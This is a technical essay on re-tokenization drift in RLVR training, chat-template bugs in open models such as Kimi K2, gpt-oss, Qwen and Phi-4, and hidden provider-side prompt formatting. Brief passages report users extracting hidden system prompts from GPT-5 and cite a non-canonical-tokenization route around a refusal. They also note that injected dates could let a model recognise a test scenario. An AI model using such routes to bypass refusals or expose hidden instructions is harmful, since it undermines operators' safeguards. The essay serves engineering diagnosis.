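Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the narrow kind of drift. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answer.) They generated 2,048 completions for each of four models in three settings, decoded each one to text and encoded it again. This is the share of completions whose token IDs changed:

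| Model | Three-digit addition | GSM8K maths problems | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The 5.18% of completions that were affected differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all generated tokens changed in every setting. In 201 of the 274 stretches of text whose tokens changed, the tokenizer merged tokens that the model had generated separately. In another 65, it put a token boundary in a different place, as in "having", and in only 8 did it split a token.

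Dong and Qin excluded a few completions whose differences weren't alternative splits of the same text. In three of these, Llama had spelled out a control token's name in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned that text into the real control token.

Dong and Qin also constructed some cases to test templates and tool calls. When they rendered a conversation with and without an extra turn, the shared part had the same text in 2 of 6 cases. When they sorted the keys of a tool call or removed its optional spaces, the text changed in all 9 cases. These aren't rates for real agents, since they chose the cases, and reformatting a call will usually change its text. But in all 15 cases, the tokens changed only when the text did, so templates and tool calls seem to cause a different problem from the one in the table.

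Drift can also occur at the join between a model's text and a tool's result. Dong and Qin encoded 1,301 maths solutions containing calculator results in two ways, first as separate pieces and then as a whole. The tokens differed at only 19 of 8,564 joins. Each time, encoding the whole solution had merged the "=" at the end of the model's text with a full stop or minus sign at the start of the result.

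### How much one changed token matters

To see how sensitive training is to such changes, Dong and Qin computed two updates from the same copy of a model. Both used the same completions and scores. One used the original tokens, and in the other they split some tokens into two pieces that spell the same text. They measured the distance between the updates relative to their average length:

`c = |U₁ − U₂| / ((|U₁| + |U₂|) / 2)`

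They then divided by the same measure for two different batches of completions:

`R = c(original tokens, split tokens) / c(original batch, different batch)`

R is 0 if splitting has no effect and 1 if it moves the update as far as using different data would. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on addition, splitting one random token per completion, about one in 25 tokens, gave an R of 0.556. Splitting the earliest possible token instead gave 0.715, and splitting the latest gave 0.433, although the early and late tokens also differed in their text.

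Splitting more tokens moved the update further in all four models. R rose from 0.475 with 3% of tokens split to 0.945 with about a third split. These effects are surprisingly large for edits that leave the text unchanged, but 3% is nearly 40 times the highest rate in the audit. The experiment also splits tokens, whereas real re-encoding mostly merges them.

A large displacement might be harmless if its direction were random each time, because it would average out over many batches. Dong and Qin measured how much the displacements share a direction, on a scale from 0 (no shared direction) to 1 (identical displacements). With a third of the tokens split, the value was 0.145, compared with about 0.01 for displacements caused by changing the batch. With 3% split, it was only 0.026, which is hard to tell apart from noise. Splitting a single early token in each completion gave 0.160.

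Reweighting probably can't remove the problem. Trainers often correct for a mismatch by scaling each token's contribution, and vLLM had already argued that this wouldn't work for drift. Dong and Qin prove a version of the claim for a toy model that can write only "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb". Suppose it writes "ab" and the trainer takes a step of size λ. If each whole string is one token, the step lowers the scores of the other strings in proportion to their probabilities, so

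`change in log(P(ba) / P(bb)) = λ × (P(bb) − P(ba))`

If each letter is a token, the step affects only the choice of first letter and the choice of second letter after "a", so the ratio of "ba" to "bb" stays the same whatever the weights. Unless those two strings are equally likely, the two versions agree only when the step is zero. The proof doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, which doesn't store its choices in separate tables like this. In Dong and Qin's experiments, though, a substantial difference remained with all five training objectives.

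A preregistered experiment tested whether splitting tokens lowers accuracy, using 18 pairs of training runs on GSM8K. In each pair, one run used the original tokens and the other had a tenth of them split. The run with the original tokens had higher final accuracy in 14 pairs. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero.

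The registered analysis looks stronger, at 2.9 points with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But it drops pairs where the original-token run scored below 10%, and both dropped pairs had favoured the split tokens. Dong and Qin acknowledge that this rule biases the result and report the analysis of all 18 pairs first, which seems right. Training is also very noisy, and changing only the order of the data gave differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

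The earlier, unplanned runs include 30 on a multiplication task with less than 5% of tokens split. The original tokens did better in 16 of those 30, about as many as expected by chance.

### Reports of collapse

Other teams report training collapses, which are far worse than losing a point or two of accuracy. In *AT2PO*, Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a training method called Tree-GRPO on Qwen3 models, and several runs collapsed very early. The original code decoded the model's output, added tool results as text and encoded everything again before each update. Zong and colleagues stored the generated token IDs instead. Training then remained stable in their comparison on Qwen3-4B, and they attribute the collapses "primarily" to retokenization drift.

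He and Xie, who built a connector between an agent framework and the inference server SGLang, trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems with a Python tool. When they trained without the generated token IDs, the score rose at first, but training collapsed before step 50.

Neither report gives the number of tokens that had changed. Both compare whole pipelines, and storing token IDs can remove template and parser changes as well as the narrow kind of drift.

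Reports from developers of large models don't isolate the problem either. *GLM-5* (2026) calls keeping the generated tokens "critical" for its asynchronous training but gives no comparison. Yang and colleagues reduced the average gap between the log-probabilities in training and generation from 0.021 to 0.013, but they applied two fixes at once, keeping the generated tokens and reusing the model's choices of which internal sub-networks process each token. They audited 1,402 samples and found no drift in the tokens they trained on, which shows that the first fix worked but not how much drift there was before.

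Training of this kind also collapses for other reasons:

- *SimpleTIR* (2025) blames improbable tokens. Tool output looks unlike the model's own writing, and the model's replies become stranger with each turn until they are nonsense.
- *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that training can make control tokens far too likely, which disrupts tool calls.
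- Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study cases where the generating and training software assign different probabilities to the very same tokens.
- *RTPO* (2026) counts mismatched context as one of three causes that act together, along with poor credit for individual turns and attempts that come from different versions of the model.

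### How rare drift and real collapses fit together

Length is one possible explanation, but it doesn't explain much on its own unless long reasoning or tool use makes drift far more common. Dong and Qin's completions had at most 200 tokens, while an agent may take dozens of turns. If turns are independent and 5.18% of them change, the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 50-turn attempt has about a 93% chance of at least one change. For Qwen3-8B, the model that collapsed in He and Xie's experiment, the chance is about 2% even at its highest rate of one completion in 2,048.

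A better candidate explanation is that the failing pipelines changed more than how words were split into tokens. A pipeline that rebuilds attempts from messages can change spacing, Booleans and turn markers on every tool call. Even a pipeline that only joins strings could consistently change tokens where the model's text meets the tool's. For example, the Qwen vocabulary has a single token for a closing angle bracket followed by a newline. If the model ends each call with the bracket and the tool's text starts with the newline, encoding the two together replaces the model's last token on every call, even though the text stays the same. Zong and colleagues don't say whether this happened in Tree-GRPO.

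Feedback may also play a part. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the updated model produces the next batch of attempts, so a bad update can lead to stranger output and then more drift. Dong and Qin trained on a fixed set of completions, which made the comparison clean but prevented this feedback. They also measured drift only before training, and a model on its way to collapse may choose unusual tokens much more often.

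So the audit is consistent with the collapses. There is fairly good evidence that storing token IDs can prevent a collapse, but only weak evidence that splits like "h" and "aving" cause one. A run that recorded each kind of change up to the collapse would help a lot, but neither team has published one.

### What matters when reading a log

Someone reading a log can mostly ignore the narrow kind of drift, because the text is the same and models usually handle unusual token splits well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from several families and found that they kept much of their performance when the input had non-standard splits.

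Splitting the same text into different tokens sometimes matters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness to such changes varies a lot between languages, models and tasks. Dong and Qin also cite work in which a model refused an unsafe request under the standard split but answered it under an unusual one. Recomputing token probabilities from a log also requires the original token IDs, because a different split has a different probability.

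Changes to the text are a bigger concern for a reader, and their importance isn't the same as in training:

| Change | Training on rebuilt tokens | Reading a log |
|---|---|---|
| "h" + "aving" becomes "hav" + "ing" | The update goes to tokens the model didn't generate | Rarely matters |
| `false` becomes `False`, or JSON gains spaces | The update goes to text the model didn't write | The call means the same, but the wording isn't the model's |
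| `Bash` becomes `bash`, or a parser fixes broken JSON | The model gets credit for a call it didn't write | A real mistake is missing |

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can perform significantly worse if the production template differs from the training format by a missing newline or a trailing space. Someone reading the logs would probably never notice the difference.

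The training framework Miles has a test that separates these cases by comparing the generated tokens with a fresh rendering of the messages, according to LMSYS. The control tokens at message boundaries have to match exactly. Between them, the test decodes both versions and compares only the text, so "having" passes however the model split it into tokens. Miles counts a mismatch outside the assistant's turns as a bug, but records one inside them as unavoidable and non-critical. The mismatches inside the assistant's turns may be the most useful ones for someone investigating an agent's behaviour, because they show where the stored message differs from what the model wrote.

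## Known template bugs and what they did

In 2025, a developer tested the tool calling of Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 on the inference server vLLM. The model produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the gap to three faults in the software around the model.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) is a test that sends 4,000 requests, counts the responses that end in a tool call, and checks each call against the tool's schema.

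| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses ending in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed the schema check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

Most of the lost calls came from a missing generation prompt. Applications request this prompt with the option `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's rendering function accepted the option through `**kwargs`, Python's catch-all for extra arguments, not as a named parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes a function only the options that match its named parameters, so it dropped this one without an error. The prompt ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text.

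The developer found this by rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a lower-level endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot's engineers then named the option explicitly in the model's files. The developer also proposed changing vLLM to pass standard template options even through a catch-all parameter.

A subtler fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that only calls a tool often has an empty string as its content. vLLM converts message content into a standard internal form, a list of parts, so the empty string became this:

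`[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`

Kimi's template was written for string content, and when a message's content was a list, it printed the list unchanged. The model's earlier turn in the prompt then began with 30 characters of Python that neither the model nor the application had written. Moonshot changed the template to check whether the content is a string or a list.

The remaining fault was in vLLM's output parser. In Kimi K2's format, the ID of a tool call includes the tool's name, as in `functions.search:2`. The parser split the ID at the full stop and read the name from the second piece, up to the colon. But the model sometimes wrote just `search:2`. Without a full stop there was no second piece, so the parser raised an error and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call.

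The model was probably copying the format of short IDs such as `search:0` in the test conversations. According to Moonshot AI, its own service had generated those IDs. That service renames every ID in the history to the long form before the model receives it, so the short IDs cause no problems there. But when an application stores a conversation from Moonshot's service and replays it on another server, the short IDs reach the model unchanged.

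After the fixes, vLLM's copy called tools at about the right times. Moonshot scores this by comparing each response with its service's response to the same request. The service had also called a tool on 82% of the requests where vLLM called one, and vLLM called a tool on 85% of the requests where the service did. Together these give a score of 83.6%. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service average 84%, so the remaining disagreement on this measure is about what randomness alone would produce.

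The article's table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 errors, but its text gives 971 and 316. The totals differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the figures may come from separate runs. Moonshot's published table also lists 1,007 valid calls. Moonshot has since added the missing `functions.` prefix to the IDs in its test data, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner test conversations.

Anyone who downloaded Kimi K2 before the repairs still has the old template under the same model name. The changelog in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Instruct* (2025) also records an earlier fix, on 15 July 2025, for a template bug that "was breaking multi-turn tool calls".

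### The errors that were left

About a quarter of vLLM's calls still failed the schema check after the fixes. The developer found that the model, through no fault of the template, sometimes called tools the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history.

Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi at the time. The service's perfect score therefore measures the model and the Enforcer together, and is weak evidence of how often the model alone would get a call right.

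Constrained decoding can also impose the wrong format. The proposed vLLM change *fix* (alexeldeib, 2026) describes a bug in which requests that forced a tool call could constrain Kimi K2.6 to generic JSON, although the model writes calls with its own control tokens. vLLM's parser looked for those tokens, so it could miss the call. The first version of the fix allowed no spaces around the tokens. A reviewer asked whether the model normally writes spaces there, and saved outputs showed that it does.

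Some complaints about Kimi had nothing to do with formatting. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of K2 Thinking's odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks AI, which hosts Kimi K2.5, describes responses that ended mid-reasoning, before the model had called a tool, because it generated an end-of-sequence token too early. Fireworks now blocks control tokens during reasoning in such requests.

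### Values of the wrong type

Kimi's printed list belongs to a family of bugs in which a template expects one type of value and gets another. Some client libraries fill unused fields with a null value. When an application sent back an old message whose reasoning field was null, Kimi K2.5's template could print "none" where the model's reasoning would go. Fireworks AI reports that replies mentioned "none" for no apparent reason and that tool calls were less reliable in long conversations, but it gives no figures. The company fixed the bug by deleting null reasoning fields before rendering.

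Tool arguments cause more trouble because they are commonly stored in two ways. OpenAI-style clients send them as a JSON string, while Hugging Face's documentation specifies an object (a set of names and values).

Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reports in its guide *gpt-oss* that Jinja templates for OpenAI's gpt-oss models put backslashes into string arguments. jscott3201 (2026) reports in *custom_pub_chat_template_gemma4.jinja* that Gemma 4's template wraps a string in a second pair of braces. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* reports that Qwen 3.8's template stops with an error when arguments are strings. DeepSeek-V3's template had the opposite problem and did not accept objects until Hugging Face patched it.

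| Official or common template | Arguments sent as a string | Arguments sent as an object |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Extra backslashes | Works |
| Gemma 4 | Extra braces | Works |
| Qwen 3.8 | Error | Works |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Works | Error |

An application that always passes arguments in the same form will therefore fail with at least one of these models. Errors are easier to notice because the request fails and someone investigates. One developer reports that Gemma 4's template raises no error when the arguments are a string. The prompt then contains `call:fn{{"city":"Tokyo"}}`, which has quotation marks and braces that the model's own format doesn't use. The model usually still gives a plausible answer, so the fault looks like a weakness of the model. The developer's replacement template raises an error for string arguments, which seems better.

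The same developer found that Gemma 4's template prints null arguments as Python's `None` instead of JSON's `null`. For example, this would happen whenever the model called a search tool and left its optional language filter empty.

### Two beginning-of-sequence tokens

If both the template and the tokenizer add a beginning-of-sequence token, the model receives two. In the talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Unsloth co-founder Han (2024) describes this as a very common mistake among people who fine-tune Llama 3. They train on two tokens, later run the model with one, and lose accuracy. Mistral and Gemma models have the same problem. Han gave no measurements, and the loss described comes from a mismatch between training and use, so it doesn't show that a second token noticeably harms a model as released.

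llama.cpp gained a warning about doubled tokens, but the program could also cause them itself. It normally removes the template's copy if the tokenizer is going to add one. To decide, it read the settings passed in with the request, which could disagree with the model's own. In that case it left both tokens in place. The fix, llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, takes the settings from the object that holds the model's template.

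### Phi-4 and the token that ends a reply

In January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han reported in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* that the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-4 used the end-of-document token to begin, end and pad sequences. Phi-4 had learned to end its chat replies with the end-of-turn token, so software that waited for the end-of-document token included the end-of-turn token in the reply. Willison wrote in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had noticed these odd endings a few days earlier without knowing the cause.

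Using one token for both ending and padding also affected fine-tuning. Training examples differ in length, so software fills out the short ones with a padding token and ignores that token when it computes the error. With Phi-4, the software therefore ignored the real endings too, and a model trained this way may never learn to stop. The Hans changed the padding token to one that Microsoft had never used in training.

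A separate bug in Phi-4's template opened an assistant turn at the end of every prompt, even when the caller had not asked for a generation prompt.

Microsoft tested and adopted Unsloth's suggested changes to Phi-4's tokenizer. In the Microsoft discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a user asked whether changing the tokens could disrupt the model. A Microsoft engineer replied that Phi-4's fine-tuning had used the end-of-turn token, but some of its earlier training text had contained the end-of-document token, which could cause such problems.

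It did. In July 2026, the same engineer proposed undoing part of the fix. The 2025 change had left only the end-of-turn token in the list that tells software when to stop, and Phi-4 often ends short replies with the other one. Microsoft's *phi-4* gives the probabilities of the next token after "The capital of France is Paris.":

| Next token | Probability | Did the software stop? |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-document | 0.72 | No |
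| End-of-turn | 0.27 | Yes |

Software that always picks the most probable token would therefore miss the end of this reply. The model then continued, often starting with a stray "user" left over from the next turn's marker, and produced unrelated text until it reached the length limit. The engineer reproduced this in two versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library and two of vLLM. The proposal lists both tokens, and replies end cleanly with that setting.

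The original bug also spread to models built on Phi-4. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user asked the maintainers of a modified version of the model to adopt the 2025 fixes. The maintainers adopted them but said they hadn't yet verified the result.

### gpt-oss and its specification

OpenAI published a library and a written guide for the Harmony format, but most inference servers use the Jinja template that came with the gpt-oss models. In a discussion on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page, the user zhuexe compared the template with the guide and found three differences.

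The most consequential bug affected text that the model writes before a tool call. Under the guide, this text can be a short plan for the user, which goes in the commentary channel. The template instead put all such text in the analysis channel, which is for private reasoning. On the next turn, the model would receive a sentence the user had already read, labelled as the model's own hidden thinking.

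The template also kept the reasoning before old tool calls indefinitely, although it dropped other old reasoning. Carrigan changed this in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*. The template now checks for a later assistant message without a tool call. If there is one, the model has already given its answer, so the template drops the reasoning that led to it.

The third difference was a missing control token, "constrain", which gpt-oss writes before the word "json" when it calls a function. The template left this token out when it rendered the call again, so the model received a slightly altered version of its own earlier output. OpenAI's library also omitted it unless the developer added it to the message by hand. An OpenAI employee explained that the library doesn't add it automatically because calls to built-in tools tend not to have it.

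Another user suspected a fourth error in the template, but the mistake was in the guide. The guide showed every final answer in a conversation ending with a "return" token, while the template wrote "return" only after the last one and "end" after the others. The OpenAI employee confirmed that the model generates "return" when it finishes an answer and that later prompts should contain "end" in its place, so changing the template to match the guide would have introduced a bug.

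Unsloth compared the output of several Jinja templates with the library's output character by character and also found extra newlines and reasoning in the wrong channel. Some of its corrections went into OpenAI's official template. But one user reports in *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?* that Unsloth's templates for the two sizes of gpt-oss then produced different prompts from each other, while OpenAI's produced identical ones.

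The largest effect anyone has claimed for a gpt-oss template fault comes from a single user on the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*. The template's system turn lists "commentary" among the valid channels even if the request includes no tools. The user removed the word in that case and ran parts of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, in the mode where the tester writes the tool definitions into the prompt as text:

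| BFCL category | Official template | Without "commentary" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calls, Python | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Simple calls, Java | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| Simple calls, JavaScript | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| Multi-turn tasks | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| No tool fits the request | 99.9% | 93.8% |

A plausible explanation is that the model sent its calls to the commentary channel, which the test didn't check. That would also explain the near-perfect score in the last row, since a response with no visible call counts as correct when no tool fits. These results don't support the user's conclusion that the fault breaks nearly every task without tool calls, because every category tests tool calling in some form. They do suggest that gpt-oss scores from this mode of BFCL can be far too low.

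### Faults reported in the Qwen templates

Most reports of faults in the official templates for Qwen 3.5 to 3.8 come from one community project, Guigand's replacement template. scchow reproduces the project's list of faults in *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8*. Some are easy to check because they produce errors. For example, the official template stops with an error when a system message appears in the middle of a conversation.

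Applications store a model's reasoning either in its own field or between tags in the message text. According to the project, Qwen 3.8's template no longer recognises reasoning in the message text, so it writes an empty thinking block and then prints the real reasoning after it. The project says that the model learned to associate empty blocks in earlier templates with tool calls, and that over 80% of turns ended too soon as a result. It doesn't describe the test behind this figure, which is therefore less well supported than the mechanism.

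Hugging Face has independently patched a related fault in the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 templates. When a message contains a closing thinking tag, the official template treats everything before the tag as reasoning, even if there is no opening tag. For example, if a user asks how Qwen3 ends its reasoning and the model replies "It writes [closing tag] and then answers", the template splits this into the reasoning "It writes" and the reply "and then answers". Qwen3's template drops old reasoning after the user's next message, so only "and then answers" remains of the reply in the prompt. Hugging Face's version splits the text only if both tags are present.

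The project also describes a bug in a C++ template engine. If a template removed a tag from the beginning of a message, the engine could delete the whole message. The log would then contain a complete question that the model never received.

Replacement templates can have bugs of their own. Until version 22.3, Guigand's template silently dropped tool arguments that were lists or single values, and it let raw thinking tags through when the reasoning was on one line. The project now has 101 automated tests, including one that generates random conversations. Switching to the template also changes the default reasoning effort and adds warnings after failed tool calls, so if scores improve, it's unclear which change helped.

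### Where the faults were, and what a log would show

Several of these faults weren't in the template at all, although people often call them template bugs.

| Stage | Fault | What the message log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Server code before rendering | Missing generation prompt (Kimi K2) | Replies that carry on the user's text, with no cause |
| Server code before rendering | Empty string becomes a list (Kimi K2) | A normal empty string |
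| Template | Null reasoning printed as "none" (Kimi K2.5) | A null field, and perhaps odd replies about "none" |
| Template | String arguments gain braces or backslashes (Gemma 4, gpt-oss) | Correct arguments |
| Template | Text for the user relabelled as reasoning (gpt-oss) | An ordinary assistant message |
| Template engine | Message deleted along with its tag | The complete message |
| Tokenizer | Two beginning-of-sequence tokens | Nothing |
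| Stop settings | Wrong or missing end token (Phi-4) | A stray marker, or text that runs on |
| Output parser | Call discarded because of its short ID (Kimi K2) | No call, but short IDs in earlier messages |

Only Phi-4's faults would be fairly easy to recognise from the log, because they left stray text in the reply. Kimi K2's missing tool calls would be obvious in a comparison with Moonshot's service, but in a single log they would look like ordinary replies that didn't need a tool.

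The bugs that changed the prompt are nearly invisible in a log. Developers found them by rendering the prompt themselves or comparing it with the output of reference code. Fireworks AI advises anyone who serves an open model to compare its Hugging Face template with the original developer's service, and to test tool calls over several turns, because most failures appear only then.

### What makes a template correct

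A template can be judged against the official file, the specification, the developer's own software or the format in the model's training data. For gpt-oss, the first three conflicted. The training format seems the best standard, since the others matter mainly as evidence of what the model learned. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and Phi-4's training included two ways to end a reply. In such cases, the model's output can be better evidence than any document. Microsoft settled the question for Phi-4 by measuring which ending token the model was more likely to produce.

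The training format can also change after release. Hugging Face's TRL, a library for training models further, replaces many official templates with patched versions. Of the 24 it documents, 18 only mark which parts of the text the model should learn to write, and don't change the prompt. The marked text includes the end-of-turn token, because the model has to produce it, but not the assistant header, because the software writes that.

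The other six can change the prompt or accept input that the official template rejects. One makes DeepSeek-V3's template accept arguments as objects, and one changes how GLM-4's template separates reasoning from the reply. The remaining four, for Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, keep every thinking block, including the empty one that Qwen3's official template deletes when a tool result arrives.

Suppose a team trains Qwen3 with the patched template and then serves it with the official one. In a run with a single user message, the prompts would differ only in a few empty thinking blocks. Once the user writes again, the official template removes all the earlier reasoning. The patched template would have kept it, so the prompt departs further from the format used in training.

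The official gpt-oss template isn't prefix-preserving, because the "return" token after an answer becomes "end" when the conversation continues. In *Add prefix-preserving training chat template for GPT-OSS*, qgallouedec (2026) suggested fixing this by writing "end" everywhere during training, but the model would then never practise the token it uses to finish an answer. qgallouedec expected no harm, because the training method only compares answers with one another. A reviewer objected that such comparisons don't protect the model's use of a token it never encounters, and that the change could affect both stopping and parsing. qgallouedec agreed that the expectation was only an intuition.

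In TRL's documentation from August 2026, the gpt-oss patch no longer includes that change and only adds the learning marks. The official gpt-oss template already passes TRL's test for tool results, so the library doesn't need to change the "return" token.

Two releases of one model can need different templates. Meta's Llama 3 comes as a base model and a chat model with the same vocabulary, but Han found that the base model had never learned the tokens that mark turns, and that some of those tokens' internal representations were zero. Fine-tuning the base model with the chat model's template can produce invalid numbers and ruin the run, even though the template is correct for the chat model.

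## Formatting done by the model provider

Outsiders found most of these template faults because they could download the files and run them, which they can't do with a hosted model such as Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini. The client sends messages, tool definitions and settings, and the provider's servers turn them into a prompt. A developer who logs everything the application sends still doesn't have the text the model received.

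### Anthropic's tool prompt

Of these three models' developers, Anthropic gives the most detailed account of this step. When a request includes tools, its interface builds a special system prompt, which Anthropic's *Define tools* outlines in this order:

| Order | Part | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sentence telling the model that it has tools | Published |
| 2 | Formatting instructions | Not published |
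| 3 | Rules for writing parameter values | Published |
| 4 | Tool definitions, in JSON Schema | The application's own |
| 5 | The application's system prompt | The application's own |
| 6 | Tool configuration | Not published |

If a request includes tools, Anthropic places its own text and every tool definition before the developer's system prompt, and the tool configuration after it. A developer who logs "You are a travel agent" as the system prompt might wrongly assume that the model reads it first. A reader of the log also can't tell whether the tool configuration contains instructions that compete with the developer's.

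According to the rules in part 3, the model should write strings and single values as they are and lists and objects as JSON, the output need not be valid XML, and Anthropic's software parses it with regular expressions (search patterns). So Claude apparently writes its calls between XML-like tags, although the client receives them as JSON. If Claude made a small mistake in a tag and the parser still read the call correctly, the mistake would not appear in the log.

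Anthropic published the same outline in October 2025, but the unpublished parts could have changed since then. The company does give the size of the text it adds. These figures from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* are in tokens and exclude the tool definitions:

| Model | Tool choice "auto" or "none" | Tool choice "any" or "tool" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 286 | Not supported |
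| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 286 | 406 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 313 | 315 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 264 | 355 |

The prompt includes this extra text only if the request lists at least one tool. The text stays even with the setting "none", which prevents Claude from calling a tool.

The `tool_choice` settings "any" and "tool" force a tool call. vLLM forces calls through constrained decoding, but Anthropic does it by writing the start of the assistant's turn. The model then skips its thinking and can't explain itself before the call, even if the user asked it to. The setting is therefore why a log of a forced call contains no reasons for it.

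Forcing a tool call adds 120 tokens on Haiku 5.5 but two on Opus 4.1. The opening of a turn should take only a few tokens, so the other hundred or so on Haiku 5.5 are probably further instructions.

In October 2025, Anthropic listed 346 tokens for Opus 4.1 with "auto" and 313 with a forced call. By October 2026, the figures were 313 and 315. Either the prompt changed under the same model name or Anthropic corrected the table, and a reader with logs from both periods can't tell which.

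Token counts provide a rough check. Anthropic's *Token counting* gives an example in which a one-line question about the weather and one small tool come to 403 tokens on Opus 5.5. Subtracting the 286 tokens of added text leaves 117, a plausible number for the question, the turn markers and the tool's definition of about 250 characters.

But the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the count as an estimate that may include tokens Anthropic adds for "system optimizations". Anthropic doesn't charge for those tokens, so the model can receive more tokens than the customer pays for.

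### How Anthropic's servers change the messages

According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the server combines consecutive user or assistant turns into one. If a user writes "Book a table for two" and then "Make it four", the log has two messages but the prompt has one turn. This is usually harmless, but it matters more when an application uses consecutive user messages for different people, because the turn boundary may have been the only thing separating their messages.

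Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes system messages that apply to a single turn. The application leaves them in the history, but the server includes each one in the prompt only for its own turn. For example, an agent's harness may use one after every batch of tool results to remind the model to keep the user informed. After twenty batches, the log contains twenty reminders and the prompt contains one. A reviewer who assumes the prompt contains all twenty may misunderstand why the harness kept repeating the reminder.

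The request's tool list can be similarly misleading, because it doesn't by itself show which tools the model could call at a given turn. A developer can declare a tool at the start but withhold it until later, or withdraw it partway through, and these changes appear as blocks inside system messages. OpenAI also has a tool search that loads definitions only when the model needs them, and an `allowed_tools` setting that restricts the model to part of the list. This setting lets the application keep the full list unchanged and so make more use of cached prompts.

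Anthropic can also store the conversation on its servers. The client then sends only the newest messages and the ID of the previous response, so a log of one request may contain only one message from a long conversation. A separate compaction request replaces earlier messages with a summary. The server may also remove earlier reasoning or switch models after a refusal.

One feature lets the client supply the ID of its previous response. The server then compares fingerprints of the previous and current prompts and reports why it couldn't reuse the cached beginning. The developer can learn from this that something near the start changed, without reading the prompt itself.

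### OpenAI and Google

According to OpenAI's guide, tool definitions go in the system message in a syntax "the model has been trained on", but the guide gives no further details of that syntax. The best available clue to it is Harmony, the format used by the gpt-oss models.

OpenAI has also written publicly about adding its own messages. In the May 2024 Model Spec that DaoCloud reproduces, the "platform" role is for messages that OpenAI adds, and "developer" is the new name for the former "system" role. The document discusses whole messages and does not cover the token format.

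Users have also found text added by the provider through experiment. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's interface and receiving the correct date, 15 August 2025. A model has no clock, so the date almost certainly came from text that OpenAI had added. When Willison added the system prompt "speak french", the model gave the same date in French, so his system prompt had not replaced OpenAI's text.

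Other users got the models to print what appears to be the hidden message. An August 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, quoted a version for GPT-5 with a knowledge cutoff, the date and advice to avoid heavy formatting such as Markdown and tables unless the user asks for it. A later post in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* gives a different version for GPT-5.2, which allows Markdown where it suits the audience, forbids emojis unless the user asks for them, and sets a default verbosity of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

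Models can generate such text without having received it, so the exact wording is uncertain. The GPT-5.2 version contains the same list of valid channels as the gpt-oss template, which makes it more believable. If both texts are accurate, anyone who compared the two models' use of Markdown through the interface was partly measuring a change in OpenAI's instructions. The date can also interfere with tests, because a model in a simulated business set in 2030 would receive today's date along with the fictional one and might identify the scenario as a test.

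The evidence about roles is weaker. In *System and Developer Roles in messages and Instructions in Responses.Create?*, a forum user claims that OpenAI now reserves the system role for itself, and that callers can't send a true system message to reasoning models such as GPT-5. This fits the Model Spec and the gpt-oss template's treatment of system messages.

Google's published material mostly covers token counting. *Understand and count tokens* says that the input total includes system instructions and tools, so they presumably enter the prompt in some form. In an example in *Counting tokens*, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." is 10 tokens when the developer counts it in advance and 11 in the usage record afterwards. The extra token could be a beginning-of-sequence token, but the two counts aren't enough to confirm that.

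| Provider | Documented | Inferred | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Order and size of the tool prompt; merging of consecutive turns; prefilled turn for forced calls | XML-like tool calls; extra instructions for forced calls on some models | Formatting instructions; tool configuration; content of the "system optimizations" |
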